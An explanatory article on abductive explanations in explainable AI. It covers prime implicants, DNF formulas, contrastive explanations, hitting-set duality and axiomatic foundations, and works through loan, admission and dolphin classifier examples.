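# Abductive explanations for black-box classifiers: when a short rule or DNF exactly matches a model's behaviour

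## What are black-box classifiers, rules and disjunctive normal form?

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input is. Several such explanations joined by "or" make a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and with enough of them the formula reproduces the classifier exactly. Abductive explanations are part of explainable AI, which studies how people can understand the outputs of trained models, especially "black boxes", whose workings people cannot read or see. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the present line of research to two teams that independently began looking for a rigorous alternative to informal explanation methods around 2018. Most of their vocabulary is older and comes from propositional logic, the logic of statements joined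 by "and", "or" and "not".

### Classifiers and feature space

A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every input. In the simplest case, there are two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", and the input is a list of answers to yes/no questions, called features.

The definition doesn't specify how the classifier gets from input to class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a program that uses three medical tests to estimate the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers "yes" when it is at least 0.90. Each test has two possible results, so there are eight possible inputs. A small decision graph, in effect a flow chart without probabilities, gives the same answer on all eight. The program and the graph are therefore the same function, so an explanation in terms of inputs and classes that holds for one also applies to the other.

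The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, whether or not they occur in practice. Marques-Silva uses a toy classifier that separates dolphins from other animals by gills, teeth, beak and length. Gills, teeth and beak each have two values and length has three, so the feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 points. The space grows quickly with the number of features, and thirty yes/no features give more than a billion points.

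### A loan model with four features

Suppose a bank uses a model with four yes/no features: steady income (a), low debt (b), a guarantor (c) and collateral (d). It approves a loan exactly when

(a and b) or (c and d).

Four features give 16 possible applicants, and a truth table lists the model's decision for each. The model approves all four rows that combine steady income with low debt, one for each way of having or lacking a guarantor and collateral. It also approves the four rows that combine a guarantor with collateral. The applicant with all four advantages appears in both groups, so the number of approved rows is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. The model refuses the other nine, including an applicant with steady income and a guarantor but high debt and no collateral, because two favourable answers are enough only if they come from the same pair.

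### Literals, terms, rules and DNF

A literal is a statement that a single feature holds ("steady income") or does not hold ("no steady income"). Literals joined by "and" form a term, which can serve as the condition of an if-then rule, such as "if steady income and low debt, then approve". Terms joined by "or" form a DNF, which is a k-DNF if no term has more than k literals. The loan model above is a 2-DNF with two terms. Written as rules, it has one rule for each term, both with the conclusion "approve", and any applicant who fits neither rule is refused.

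The rules in such a set cannot contradict one another because they all lead to the same class, but rules that lead to different classes can. The dolphin classifier is an ordered list: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, one with many teeth is; otherwise, one of length 4 is not; any other animal is. If the rules were unordered, an animal with gills and many teeth would fit two rules with opposite conclusions, a problem Marques-Silva calls overlap. An unordered set without a default rule can also lack coverage, meaning that some inputs fit no rule. A DNF for one class, with the other class as the default, avoids both problems.

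Numerical features must first be divided into intervals. Darwiche takes a decision tree that gives a yes/no decision from a person's age and body mass index (BMI). The tree compares age only with 18 and 40, and BMI only with 25, 27 and 30. People in the same age and BMI intervals always get the same decision, so the infinitely many possible inputs reduce to 3 × 4 = 12 cases. The decision is "yes" for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, for people from 18 to under 40 with a BMI of at least 27, and for people of 40 or more with a BMI of at least 25. This is again a DNF with three terms, but its literals are now about intervals.

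### From a decision tree to a DNF

A decision tree tests one feature at each branching point and ends in leaves, each labelled with a class. One tree for the loan model first tests for steady income. If the applicant has it, the tree tests for low debt, and an applicant with low debt reaches a "yes" leaf. If debt is high, the tree tests for a guarantor and then for collateral, and only an applicant with both reaches a "yes". An applicant without steady income goes straight to the guarantor and collateral tests, and again needs both for a "yes".

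To turn the tree into a DNF, take each path from the top to a "yes" leaf, join the literals along it with "and", and join the resulting terms with "or". The loan tree has three such paths:

(a and b) or (a and not b and c and d) or (not a and c and d).

Every applicant follows exactly one path, so no two of these terms can hold at once. The terms cover four, one and two rows of the truth table, which add up to the seven approvals. Applying the same procedure to the four "no" leaves gives a DNF for the nine refusals.

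The formula from the tree is exact, but it has nine literals where the original has four. A formula with one four-literal term for each approved row is also exact and has 28 literals. One function can have many DNFs, and how short the shortest can be is a separate question. Deriving a DNF from a tree can make it longer than necessary. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, gave the complete truth table of this function to two learning procedures. Their own procedure, which builds DNFs directly, found a two-term formula that matches all 16 rows. CART, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, needed four levels of tests to fit the same table.

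### Implicants and prime implicants

The decision doesn't need the extra literals in the tree's formula; they appear only because the tree tested those features on the way. In logic, a term is an implicant of a class if the classifier gives that class to every input for which the term holds. "Steady income and low debt and guarantor" is an implicant of approval because both applicants who fit it, with and without collateral, get the loan. "Steady income and guarantor" is not, because the applicant with high debt and no collateral fits it but doesn't get the loan.

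An implicant is prime if removing any literal would lose the guarantee. Removing the guarantor from "steady income and low debt and guarantor" leaves "steady income and low debt", which is prime because neither condition guarantees approval by itself. The long term from the tree, "a and not b and c and d", shrinks in the same way to "c and d". Approval has exactly two prime implicants, the two terms of the original formula. Refusal has four, each of which makes both approval terms false: no steady income and no guarantor; no steady income and no collateral; high debt and no guarantor; high debt and no collateral.

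Trees learned from real data have the same redundancy. Marques-Silva examines a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, produced with a tool designed to find optimal sparse trees. One of its paths tests five squares to reach a class. But whenever the top-right and bottom-right corners both hold an x, the tree gives that class for all eight combinations of the other three squares, so two of the five literals are enough to guarantee it. They guarantee only the tree's output, not who wins the game, since two x's do not make a line of three.

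### Two senses of "black box"

Anyone can read the loan model, but a black box is either too complicated to understand or kept secret. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, typically deep neural networks, from proprietary ones. One proprietary example in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) is COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime and whose workings are a company secret.

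For someone who wants to compute explanations, access to a model matters more than its complexity. A neural network can be too complex for a person to follow, but a program can still reason about it mathematically if the analyst has its weights. With a query-only model, the analyst can only submit inputs and see the class returned for each. The bank's loan model fits on one line, but it would still be a black box to outsiders if the bank kept it on its server and published only its decisions.

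Darwiche distinguishes model-based methods, which use knowledge of the model's workings, from model-agnostic methods, which only query it. Darwiche writes that model-based methods are usually meant to produce explanations with hard guarantees, while model-agnostic ones tend to cope better with large models but give no such guarantees. Guidotti and colleagues point out that some analysts lack even full query access, since they may have only a fixed record of past decisions or may not know all the features the model uses. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found too little literature on either situation to survey it.

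### One decision or the whole model

An applicant with steady income and low debt, but no guarantor or collateral, may want to know why the bank approved the loan. The rule "if steady income and low debt, then approve" explains that decision. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general needs the whole formula. Guidotti and colleagues call an account of a single decision local and an account of the model's entire logic global.

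A local explanation is meant to explain one prediction, but it may also hold for other inputs. The applicant's rule is an implicant, so it holds for every other applicant with steady income and low debt. It is incomplete as a global explanation only because some people get loans by the other route. Global methods therefore often look for several rules together. *CFIRE* (2025), for instance, builds one rule for each class of a black-box model, with a DNF as the rule's condition.

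### Exact agreement and fidelity

A formula agrees exactly with a model if the two give the same class on every point of the feature space. Many explanation methods aim only for approximate agreement. According to Rudin, "explanation" most commonly refers to a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Such a model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs, from some stated set, on which it agrees with the black box.

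The single rule "approve if steady income and low debt, otherwise refuse" can serve as a surrogate for the loan model. Over the full truth table, it matches the model on four approvals and all nine refusals, but wrongly refuses the three applicants who qualify only through a guarantor and collateral. Its fidelity is therefore 13 out of 16, or about 81%. Without those three applicants, it would be 100%, so a fidelity figure means little unless you know which inputs were used to calculate it.

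Guidotti and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares a classifier's output with the truth. If many of the borrowers the bank approves never repay, the loan model is inaccurate, but the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)" still has perfect fidelity because it reproduces all the model's decisions, including the mistakes.

### Solvers and NP-hardness

A person can compare a formula with a model row by row when there are 16 rows, but not when there are a billion. A solver is a program that decides whether any input satisfies a given set of constraints, so it can prove that no counterexample exists. To confirm that steady income and low debt guarantee a loan, we can use the solver to search for an input with steady income and low debt that the model refuses. If there is none, the guarantee holds over the whole feature space. The solver needs a description of the model that it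 can process, which may exist even when people can't read the model, but query access alone doesn't provide one.

Many of the search problems behind exact explanations are NP-hard, which means that a method that solved one of them quickly in every case would yield a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quickly" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in all of mathematics that month in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often much easier. Marques-Silva counts the belief that large NP-hard problems are hopeless among the common misconceptions in machine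 learning, and notes that modern solvers for Boolean formulas routinely handle millions of variables and tens of millions of constraints.

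## What makes a set of feature values an abductive explanation?

A precise definition of an abductive explanation, or AXp, has to state which inputs the guarantee covers.

Let f be the classifier and v the input. A set A of features is sufficient for the decision f(v) if

for every allowed input x: if x agrees with v on every feature in A, then f(x) = f(v).

A set of features A is sufficient if the class stays the same whenever those features keep their values in v, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A weak AXp is a sufficient set that may contain unnecessary features. By default, every point in the feature space is allowed.

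### AXps of the loan model

The vector (1,1,1,1) represents an applicant with steady income (a), low debt (b), a guarantor (c) and collateral (d), and a 0 marks a missing advantage. Steady income and low debt guarantee approval together but not separately, so {a, b} is an abductive explanation (AXp) of the decision to approve this applicant. The set {c, d} is another. The set {a, b, c} is only a weak AXp because it guarantees approval even without c.

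The model refuses applicant (1,0,1,0), who has steady income and a guarantor but high debt and no collateral. The only AXp is {b, d}, meaning "high debt and no collateral", because those two facts rule out both ways to be approved. An AXp lists only features, and their values come from the input. For (1,1,1,1), the same set {b, d} would mean "low debt and collateral", which isn't sufficient for approval.

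A sufficient set stays sufficient when you add a feature, because fewer inputs then remain to check. As Marques-Silva points out, this means you can test minimality by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the rest is still sufficient, instead of trying every subset. It also means that every decision has at least one AXp, because the full set of features is always sufficient and dropping unnecessary features one by one must end in an AXp. If a classifier gives every input the same class, that AXp is the empty set. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that an AXp always exists from the properties of prime implicants.

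For yes/no features, the AXps of an input are the prime implicants of its class that the input satisfies. The loan model has four prime implicants of refusal. The applicant (1,0,1,0) satisfies one of them and so has one AXp, while (0,0,0,0) satisfies all four and has four AXps. Marques-Silva calls a prime implicant a "global AXp" when it isn't tied to a particular input. Joining the global AXps of approval with "or" gives back the loan formula.

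### Abduction and the origin of the names

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to an illness. In logic, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

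*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) puts classification into this form. The theory is a formula that encodes the classifier, the hypotheses are the input's feature values, and the observation is the class. In the loan example, the theory is "approve exactly when (a and b) or (c and d)", the hypotheses for the input (1,1,1,1) are a, b, c and d, and the observation is "approved". The theory together with a and b entails approval. Consistency needs no separate check, because the input satisfies both the theory and all its own feature values.

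Unlike the doctor, who doesn't know whether the patient has the illness, the bank already knows that all four facts about the applicant are true. The only open question is which of them are enough, so an AXp involves none of the guesswork that people often associate with abduction.

The logic behind abductive explanations predates explainable AI. Ignatiev and colleagues credit Pierre Marquis, who in 1991 extended prime implicants from propositional to first-order logic, which can also express statements about numbers. They describe abductive reasoning as a well-known way to compute explanations and claim novelty only for its use in explainable AI. Their approach works for any model that can be encoded as constraints for a solver, and they tried it on neural networks.

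The other founding team, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), didn't start from abduction. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, they turned probabilistic classifiers into equivalent decision diagrams, then looked for features that, once fixed, let you change all the others freely without affecting the decision. They called the result a prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. Two years later, Darwiche and Hirth renamed it a "sufficient reason" to distinguish it from other kinds of reason they were introducing. One is the "complete reason", which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". For (1,1,1,1) the complete reason is the whole loan formula, but for (1,1,0,0) it is just "a and b".

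All these names are still in use. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, lists "sufficient reason", "prime implicant" and "minimal sufficient reason" as names for what it calls an abductive explanation. With yes/no features, they all refer to the same sets of feature values.

### Contrastive explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about why than about what would have to be different for it to be approved. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, formalised this question with contrastive explanations, or CXps. A set Y of features is a weak CXp if some allowed input agrees with v on every feature outside Y but has a different class from v. A CXp is a weak CXp that contains no smaller weak CXp.

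The refused applicant (1,0,1,0) has two CXps, {b} and {d}, because the model would approve the same applicant with either lower debt, (1,1,1,0), or collateral, (1,0,1,1). The model would refuse the applicant (1,1,1,1) only if at least one feature in each of the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} changed, so the CXps are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

Changing the features in a CXp can change the model's decision, but when a feature has more than two values, some changes may not. For example, the dolphin classifier classifies an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 as a dolphin. Length alone is a CXp because changing it to 4, with the other features fixed, changes the class to non-dolphin. Changing the length to 3 leaves the class unchanged.

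In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) propose a stricter notion, the "conjunctive counterfactual explanation", which guarantees the change by specifying both the new values and the old values that have to stay. They build one by taking a CXp, making the change, and finding an AXp for the changed input. For example, lowering the debt in (1,0,1,0) gives (1,1,1,0), whose AXp is {a, b}. If the applicant lowers their debt and keeps their steady income, the model therefore approves the loan whatever happens to the guarantor and collateral.

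Steady income appears in no AXp and no CXp of the original refusal. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a feature as irrelevant to a decision if it occurs in no AXp, so income is irrelevant to this refusal. That label applies only to the present decision. Lower debt would help this applicant only if the income stays steady, so quitting a job could still hurt the applicant's chances later.

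The term "necessary reason" can also be confusing because it has two meanings. Darwiche and Hirth use it for a decision's sufficient reason when there is only one, so {b, d} is the necessary reason for refusing (1,0,1,0). The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, following later work that Darwiche co-wrote, gives "necessary reasons" as another name for CXps. In that sense, the same refusal has two necessary reasons, {b} and {d}.

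### Hitting-set duality

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of the sets. For any input, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and the CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. Four applicants illustrate this:

| Applicant (a,b,c,d) | Decision | AXps | CXps |
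|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | approve | {a,b}, {c,d} | {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d} |
| (1,1,0,0) | approve | {a,b} | {a}, {b} |
| (1,0,1,0) | refuse | {b,d} | {b}, {d} |
| (1,0,0,0) | refuse | {b,c}, {b,d} | {b}, {c,d} |

For (1,1,1,1), a minimal set that hits both AXps, {a, b} and {c, d}, contains one feature from each, which gives the four CXps {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Conversely, a set that hits all four CXps but leaves out a must contain both c and d, and {c, d} is enough. If the set contains a, it still needs either b or both c and d to hit {b, c} and {b, d}. The minimal sets are therefore {a, b} and {c, d}, the two AXps.

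If a set A of fixed features misses some CXp, then all the features in that CXp are free to change, and some change to them alters the class, so A is not sufficient. Conversely, if A is not sufficient, then some input agrees with v on A but has a different class. The features on which that input differs from v form a weak CXp, which contains a CXp that A misses. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal ones. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp.

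In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues derived the hitting-set relation from older work on contradictions. Asserting all the feature values of v contradicts the claim that the classifier does not give v's class. An AXp is a minimal set of those values that still contradicts the claim. A CXp is a minimal set of values to withdraw so that the contradiction disappears. Raymond Reiter had established the relation in the 1980s for the diagnosis of faulty systems, where the corresponding sets are groups of components that can't all be working and groups whose failure would account for the fault. Because of this connection, researchers in explainable AI could use existing algorithms to list all the explanations of a decision.

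By duality, a feature occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp. A feature that occurs in every AXp is a CXp by itself, because it alone hits all of them. Debt is such a feature for the refused applicant (1,0,0,0), since lower debt alone would bring approval. Darwiche and Hirth call such a feature value a necessary characteristic.

With yes/no features, changing one necessary characteristic always changes the decision, but changing two may not. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes when Z holds and X and Y are either both true or both false. When all three hold, each is necessary. Changing X or Y alone changes the output to no, but changing both restores the yes, with a different sufficient reason.

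### Subset-minimal and minimum-size explanations

An AXp is subset-minimal, which means that if any feature is removed, the rest no longer guarantee the decision. Another AXp for the same decision may still be shorter. The loan model has no example of this because all its AXps have two features.

An admission classifier in the paper by Shih and colleagues shows it better. This classifier estimates the probability that a university will admit an applicant and says yes at 0.50 or above. It uses four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and a good enough grade average (GPA). The paper's table of all 16 decisions implies three AXps for an applicant with all four:

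- work experience and GPA;
- first-time applicant, entrance exam and GPA;
- work experience, first-time applicant and entrance exam.

None of the three sets contains another, and dropping any feature from any of them loses the guarantee. Only "work experience and GPA" has minimum size, and *ExplAIner* uses the term "minimum abductive explanation" only for such a set. Most methods find only subset-minimal explanations because a smallest one is much harder to compute.

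*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes another limit, which is that an AXp guarantees the class but not the model's confidence. The probabilities in the same table illustrate this. An applicant with work experience, a first application and a passed exam is admitted whatever their GPA, but the estimated probability of admission is 0.997 with a good GPA and 0.564 without one, not far above the threshold.

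Choosing the shortest AXp can also hide a classifier's bias. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second admission classifier that favours applicants from rich hometowns. One applicant, Susan, passed the exam, has a high GPA and comes from a rich hometown. One AXp for admitting her is "passed the exam and has a high GPA", and another, equally short, is "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". Both are true and minimal, but someone who sees only the first can't tell from it that the classifier favours rich hometowns.

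A decision can have a very large number of AXps, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes choosing among them as an open challenge. One way to summarise them is to score each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. The paper calls this measure unbiased, but it gives short and long AXps the same weight. In the first admission example, each of the four features appears in two of the three AXps, so they all score two thirds. The scores don't show that work experience and GPA together are enough.

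### Exact values and ranges

The standard definition fixes each chosen feature at its value in v. This loses no generality with yes/no features, but when a feature has more than two possible values, an AXp can be more specific than the decision requires. For example, the dolphin of length 5 has the AXp "no gills and length 5", but "no gills and any length other than 4" also guarantees the class and applies to more animals.

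Intervals make the problem worse. Darwiche considers a person of 42 with a BMI of 28, whom the decision tree on age and BMI classifies as yes. Neither feature is sufficient alone, so the only AXp is "40 or older, with a BMI from 27 to under 30", which merely repeats the person's own two intervals. If literals may cover several intervals, there are two conditions that are more informative: being at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, and being at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. Darwiche calls the formula that joins such conditions the "general reason" for the decision. It gives more information about the thresholds that matter, but its literals are more complicated.

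### Guarantees over the whole feature space

An explanation that must hold at every point of the feature space gives the strongest possible guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing which inputs occur in practice, and an unexpected input can't break it. But the explanation may need extra conditions to rule out inputs that could never occur.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. An explanation such as "drug A and not drug B" is then longer than it needs to be, because "drug A" already implies "not drug B".

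### Guarantees under constraints

Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction only for inputs that satisfy the constraints. They prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp of this new kind, so accounting for constraints never requires a longer explanation.

They illustrate the gain with a company that shortlists computer science graduates based on four courses: Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence. Without constraints, the explanations for a student who took all four are "Logic and Knowledge Representation" and "Knowledge Representation and Probability". The university admits students to Knowledge Representation only if they take Logic or Artificial Intelligence, and Artificial Intelligence requires Probability. Every student who takes Knowledge Representation therefore also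 takes Logic or Probability, so "Knowledge Representation" alone is enough to explain the decision.

Existing kinds of solver can do the calculation. To explain a positive decision, they count every impossible input as positive too and look for ordinary AXps. Gorji and Rubin show that counting impossible inputs as negative instead gives the longest explanations, because these then have to exclude the impossible inputs.

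Suppose the bank in the loan example accepts a guarantor only from applicants who also offer collateral, which leaves 12 of the 16 applicants possible. For (1,1,1,1), the AXp {c, d} shrinks to {c}, because a guarantor now implies collateral and the two together bring approval. The shorter explanation is reliable only if applicants satisfy the constraint. If a clerk mistakenly lets (1,0,1,0) into the system, the model refuses the loan even though the applicant has a guarantor.

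Restricting the inputs can also create explanations that are correct but unhelpful. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) consider a classifier that returns yes exactly when feature 1 is false, with the constraint that feature 2 is true whenever feature 1 is. If both are false, "feature 2 is false" becomes an AXp because it forces feature 1 to be false, even though the classifier never uses feature 2.

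Such explanations can multiply quickly. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, there are n yes/no features and the class simply equals the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is true exactly when at least half of n, rounded down, of the others are true. Without the constraint, an input with all features true has one AXp, the last feature. Once the definition considers only possible inputs, every group of n/2 other features, again rounded down, becomes an AXp too. For 21 features that adds 184,756 explanations of ten features each, all of them roundabout ways of saying that the last feature is true. (The paper's own formula gives a larger number, because it counts subsets of all n features although the last one can't belong to these groups.)

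This problem arises because the definition uses constraints to discard impossible inputs but does not account for how they also make one explanation follow from another. Cooper and Amgoud therefore compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one for the same decision covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

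The same filter works on the loan model with the new guarantor rule. The refused applicant (1,0,0,0) has the AXps {b, c}, "high debt and no guarantor", and {b, d}, "high debt and no collateral". Under the new rule, anyone without collateral also lacks a guarantor, so {b, c} covers every case that {b, d} covers, and others, and the filter keeps only {b, c}.

Filtering explanations by coverage takes a lot of computation. A single solver call can settle whether a set is sufficient, but deciding whether another explanation has wider coverage belongs to a harder class of problems, which computer scientists don't expect a moderate number of such calls to solve in general. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also study versions that check only a sample of inputs, which need much less computation but lose the guarantee outside the sample. Gorji and Rubin had earlier considered a similar coverage requirement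 and decided against it, because it can eliminate a shorter explanation in favour of a more general one. The choice between the two depends on whether the reader wants to remember the explanation or apply it to other cases.

### Guarantees near the input

Another way to restrict the inputs is to consider only those close to v. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a distance-restricted AXp by adding to the usual definition the condition that x lies within a distance ε of v. The user chooses ε and how to measure distance, for instance by the number of features that differ. Distance-restricted CXps have the same added condition, and the hitting-set duality still holds. If distance is the number of differing features and ε is the total number of features, every input is within ε of v, so the definition is equivalent to the ordinary one.

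Their example classifier has three numerical features and predicts class 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the ordinary AXp contains all three features, since a large enough change to any one of them changes the class. If the changes to the three features can add up to at most 1, the AXp is just {x₁}, because with x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3, which is below the limit of 4.

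Restricting explanations to inputs within a distance ε of v lets researchers use existing tools to compute them. An adversarial example is an input close to v that the model puts in a different class, and many programs search for these in neural networks. A distance-restricted AXp is a minimal set of features that, once fixed, leaves no adversarial example within ε. Using one of these programs, Huang and Marques-Silva computed explanations for networks with 300 ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. They put the limit of earlier exact methods at about 20 units.

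An explanation that holds only near the input makes a much weaker claim. In the numerical example, "x₁ = 1" guarantees class 1 near the input, but the model gives class 0 to (1, 10, 10). If the neighbourhood allows only one feature of the approved applicant (1,1,1,1) to change, the model approves every input in it, so the AXp is the empty set. The applicant learns that no single change would reverse the approval, but not which features it depends on. If two features may change, the four CXps reappear, and so do the AXps {a, b} and {c, d}.

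*FAME* (2026) also works within a stated domain of inputs. It computes bounds on a neural network's outputs and keeps enough features fixed for the bounds to rule out a change of class. The result is guaranteed to be a weak AXp over that domain, but it may not be minimal, because the bounds are conservative and may fail to certify a smaller sufficient set.

The choice of allowed inputs also determines where a DNF built from the explanations matches the model. AXps over the whole feature space can be joined with "or" into a DNF that agrees with the model everywhere, and AXps under constraints can be joined into one that agrees on every input satisfying the constraints. A distance-restricted AXp is guaranteed to hold only for inputs close to v, so a DNF that uses it without that condition can be wrong on inputs farther away.

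## Why would a formula that exactly reproduces a model be a good explanation?

An exact formula always agrees with the model, so any conclusion a reader draws from it about the model's decisions is true. This is the basic argument for treating such a formula as an explanation, and critics have objected to most of its parts.

### The case for an exact formula

If an exact DNF describes when a model approves, any term that is true of an input is a sufficient reason for the approval, or contains one if some of its literals are unnecessary. No approval therefore needs an explanation longer than the longest term. A refusal makes every term in that DNF false, so a short explanation of it has to come from a second DNF that describes refusals. This is why Cooper and colleagues call a classifier interpretable only if both classes have DNFs with short terms.

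The terms also cover every decision. A set of explanations for individual applicants may leave some decisions unexplained, and a reader can't tell which ones.

A single AXp can hide a bias, as in the case of Susan and the rich hometowns, but an exact formula has to contain every feature that ever changes the model's decision. This is because changing a feature that isn't in the formula never changes the formula's output. For example, *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a bank that accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners, so every exact DNF for this classifier contains the applicant's sex.

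A formula that is only nearly exact can still mislead people about the model. *How do I fool you?*, a 2019 paper on misleading explanations, starts from the observation that a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect a black box's biases. Its study with domain experts showed that such explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model.

An exact rule is easier to refute than a vaguer explanation because a single counterexample is enough. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation from an informal method that was consistent with both a declined and an approved loan application. If it had been stated as a rule guaranteeing approval, the declined application would have been a counterexample.

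Finally, a person can apply the formula without access to the model. For example, a debt adviser who has the loan formula can work out whether paying off a debt would get a client a loan. Researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can work through it by hand in a reasonable time.

### The axioms of Amgoud and Ben-Naim

Another argument for sufficient reasons starts from general properties that explanations should have and asks which explanations have them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, define an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and a class and returns a set of reasons for the class, each of which is a set of literals. They propose ten axioms. Three are enough to derive sufficient reasons:

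- **Feasibility:** every reason for a class is true of at least one input in that class.
- **Representativity:** for every input in a class, at least one reason for that class is true of it.
- **Coherence:** no input can satisfy reasons for two different classes.

Together, the three properties imply that every reason guarantees its class, though none of them requires this on its own. Suppose an explainer gave "steady income" as a reason for approval. The applicant (1,0,1,0) has steady income, but the model refuses the loan. By Representativity, some reason for refusal must be true of this applicant, who would then satisfy reasons for both classes, which Coherence forbids. The same argument excludes any reason that is true of even one input from another class. Feasibility excludes contradictory conditions such as "low debt and high debt", which would guarantee any class because no input satisfies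 them.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim also prove the converse, that an explainer satisfies the three axioms whenever its reasons are consistent and sufficient and cover every input. So the axioms hold exactly when the reasons for each class, joined by "or", form an exact DNF of that class with no contradictory terms.

The three axioms don't require the DNF to be short. A formula with one four-literal term for each of the seven approved applicants satisfies them, provided refusals are handled the same way. A fourth axiom, Irreducibility, excludes reasons with unnecessary literals, which leaves only prime implicants. More than one explainer can satisfy all four axioms, although Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that only the one that returns every prime implicant of a class does. For example, the formula "(a and b) or (not a and c)" has a third prime implicant, "b and c", but the first two terms already cover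 every case, so an explainer can omit the third and still satisfy the axioms. This helps anyone who wants a short formula, because a complete list of prime implicants can be much longer than necessary.

The Coreness axiom allows only "core" literals in a reason, meaning literals that every input in the class has. In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's admission example, passing the entrance exam is core to admission because nobody gets in without it, but no literal is core to rejection. The loan model has no core literals for either class, since applicants can qualify or fail in different ways, so an explainer that obeys Coreness would have nothing informative to report about loans. Coreness is also incompatible with Exhaustivity, which requires every literal relevant to a class to appear in some reason. The choice between these axioms depends on whether the reader wants to know what is sufficient for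 a decision or what is necessary for it. For readers who ask what would change a decision, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) derives five fundamentally different types of explanation from different sets of axioms.

The axiomatic argument will not persuade everyone, because Representativity and Coherence together come close to requiring exactness, and a person content with rules that usually hold has no reason to accept both. But giving them up can allow explanations to conflict. Suppose an explainer has only two past decisions to work from, the approval of (1,1,0,0) and the refusal of (0,0,1,0). In this sample, "steady income" is sufficient for approval and "guarantor" is sufficient for refusal, so an applicant with both has an explanation for each outcome. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that explainers that search for minimal sufficient reasons in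 a sample violate Coherence in general, and they regard this family as an abstraction of the popular methods Anchors and LIME. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, later found that some desirable properties of sample-based explainers are incompatible with each other. The family they single out satisfies two key properties that are compatible with all the others, and it too provides sufficient reasons, in the form of weak AXps.

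### Sufficient conditions and causes

People who ask why something happened usually want a cause, but a sufficient condition need not be a cause. Liu and Lorini reply that AXps already rest on a causal idea. They draw on the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, who hold that a causal explanation depends on a relationship that stays stable when someone intervenes to change its variables.

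In Liu and Lorini's example, a bank that favours men has refused Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The abductive explanation (AXp) is "not male and not an owner", because she would still be refused if her job or address changed. The contrastive explanation (CXp) is "not male", because changing that would reverse the refusal. They add that a classifier, viewed as a function, has only inputs and an output, with nothing in between. Many disputes about causation, including the one about correlation, arise only in more complex systems.

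This is a good answer to the question of which facts about Alice produced the bank's output, but it doesn't help with causes in the outside world. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients had a lower risk because doctors treated them more aggressively. A formula with asthma as a condition for "low risk" could describe this classifier perfectly and still be dangerous as medical advice. But researchers found the mistake by inspecting the model, so an accurate account of a bad rule is still useful.

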